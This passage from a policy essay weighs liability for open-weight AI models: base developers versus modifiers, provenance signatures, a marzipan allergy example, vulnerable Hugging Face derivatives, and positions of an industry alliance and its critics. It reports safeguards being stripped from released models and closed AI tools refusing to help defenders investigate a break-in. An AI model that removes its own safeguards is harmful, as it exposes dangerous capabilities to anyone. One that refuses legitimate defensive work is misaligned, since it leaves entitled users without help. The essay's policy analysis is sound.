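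The base developer decides what the weights can do, though it can't stop a hobbyist from editing them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous abilities in larger models. The developer of an 8-billion-parameter model should have little to answer for. If a model can plan an attack unaided, I think its developer should answer for releasing the weights without first testing an uncensored version. Making the developer pay for every crime committed after a careful release would be harder to justify, because that would amount to a ban on open models.

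A developer may also have to prove that a model isn't its own. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a service that sells access to an illegally adapted image model while claiming to run the original. The original's developer could then be sued or lose its reputation. A reliable way to tell the two models apart would protect the developer and help investigators look for whoever made the change.

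Some flaws come with the base model. Suppose the base model has learned that marzipan, which is made of almonds, contains no nuts, and the hotel assistant repeats this to a guest with a nut allergy. The founders' hundred hotel prompts would reveal the error only if one mentioned marzipan. The base developer introduced the error and could correct it once for everybody.

The correction wouldn't reach the hotel automatically, however, because the developer of an open-weight model depends on those who modified it to adopt the new version, as Tse and colleagues note. The founders would have to fine-tune the corrected model and test it again. The base developer should bear most of the responsibility until the founders have had a warning and reasonable time to act, when it should pass to them.

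Warnings about security flaws often don't carry over from a model to its derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counts a model as vulnerable if a public security database has flagged it, often because loading the file can run hidden code. The paper found 16,977 such models on Hugging Face. People had used 136 of them as bases for 419 derivatives, which had almost 23,000 downloads in total. The database had flagged only 43 of those derivatives.

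One flagged model, which classifies the mood of a text, had 24 derivatives. Only four had switched to a file format designed not to run code, and most of them had never been scanned, so the count of 43 may be too low. But a flag doesn't prove that anyone meant harm, since the flagged model that appeared most often in software projects was one of Hugging Face's own test files.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that warnings about an original model don't carry over to its derivatives, though the danger does. A hub could partly fix this with little effort by using base-model tags to show the warning on the page of every tagged derivative, but it would still miss untagged ones.

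Existing law handles this case worst. In the EU the guest can claim from the founders, but the founders can seldom recover the money from the base developer, who therefore has little reason to look for flaws. Requiring base developers to report known faults and publish corrected versions would do more good here than imposing any duty on modifiers.

### Where the views agree and where they part

Nobody in this debate defends the stranger who attacks the clinic. Testing models before release also has broad support, and developers on both sides accept that refusals alone won't stop a determined person. The main disagreements are about whether developers should withhold some weights altogether and how far their responsibility extends after release.

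In July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). NVIDIA and partners including Hugging Face then formed an alliance that wants openness paired with safeguards, evaluation and "clear rules against malicious misuse", and opposes blanket restrictions on the most advanced open systems.

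Their best example is a break-in at Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* recounts that closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face ran the open GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. The case shows that defenders can need an open model at short notice, but not that the public needs every such model. NVIDIA also sells the chips that models run on, so it benefits when more people run their own.

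*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights misses the deeper problem, because customers can also fine-tune away the refusals of some closed models through online services. It assigns legal responsibility mainly to those who deploy modified models, platforms that host unverified ones, and people who cause foreseeable harm through misuse, and does not list base developers. The comparison with closed models is limited because a company that hosts fine-tuning can monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, makes the same point and recommends hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open release.

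Others would put more responsibility on the base developer. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* proposes stricter conditions as models become more advanced, and suggests that some weights might eventually be released only to verified users for approved purposes. This is closer to the alliance's position than it sounds, because limiting a few very capable models is not a blanket restriction. The two sides would still have to agree on where the limit lies and who sets it.

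Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. But their framework allows full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. GLM-5.3, from the company that co-wrote the framework, is a hard case for that rule because a startup was soon selling access to a version with many of the safeguards removed.
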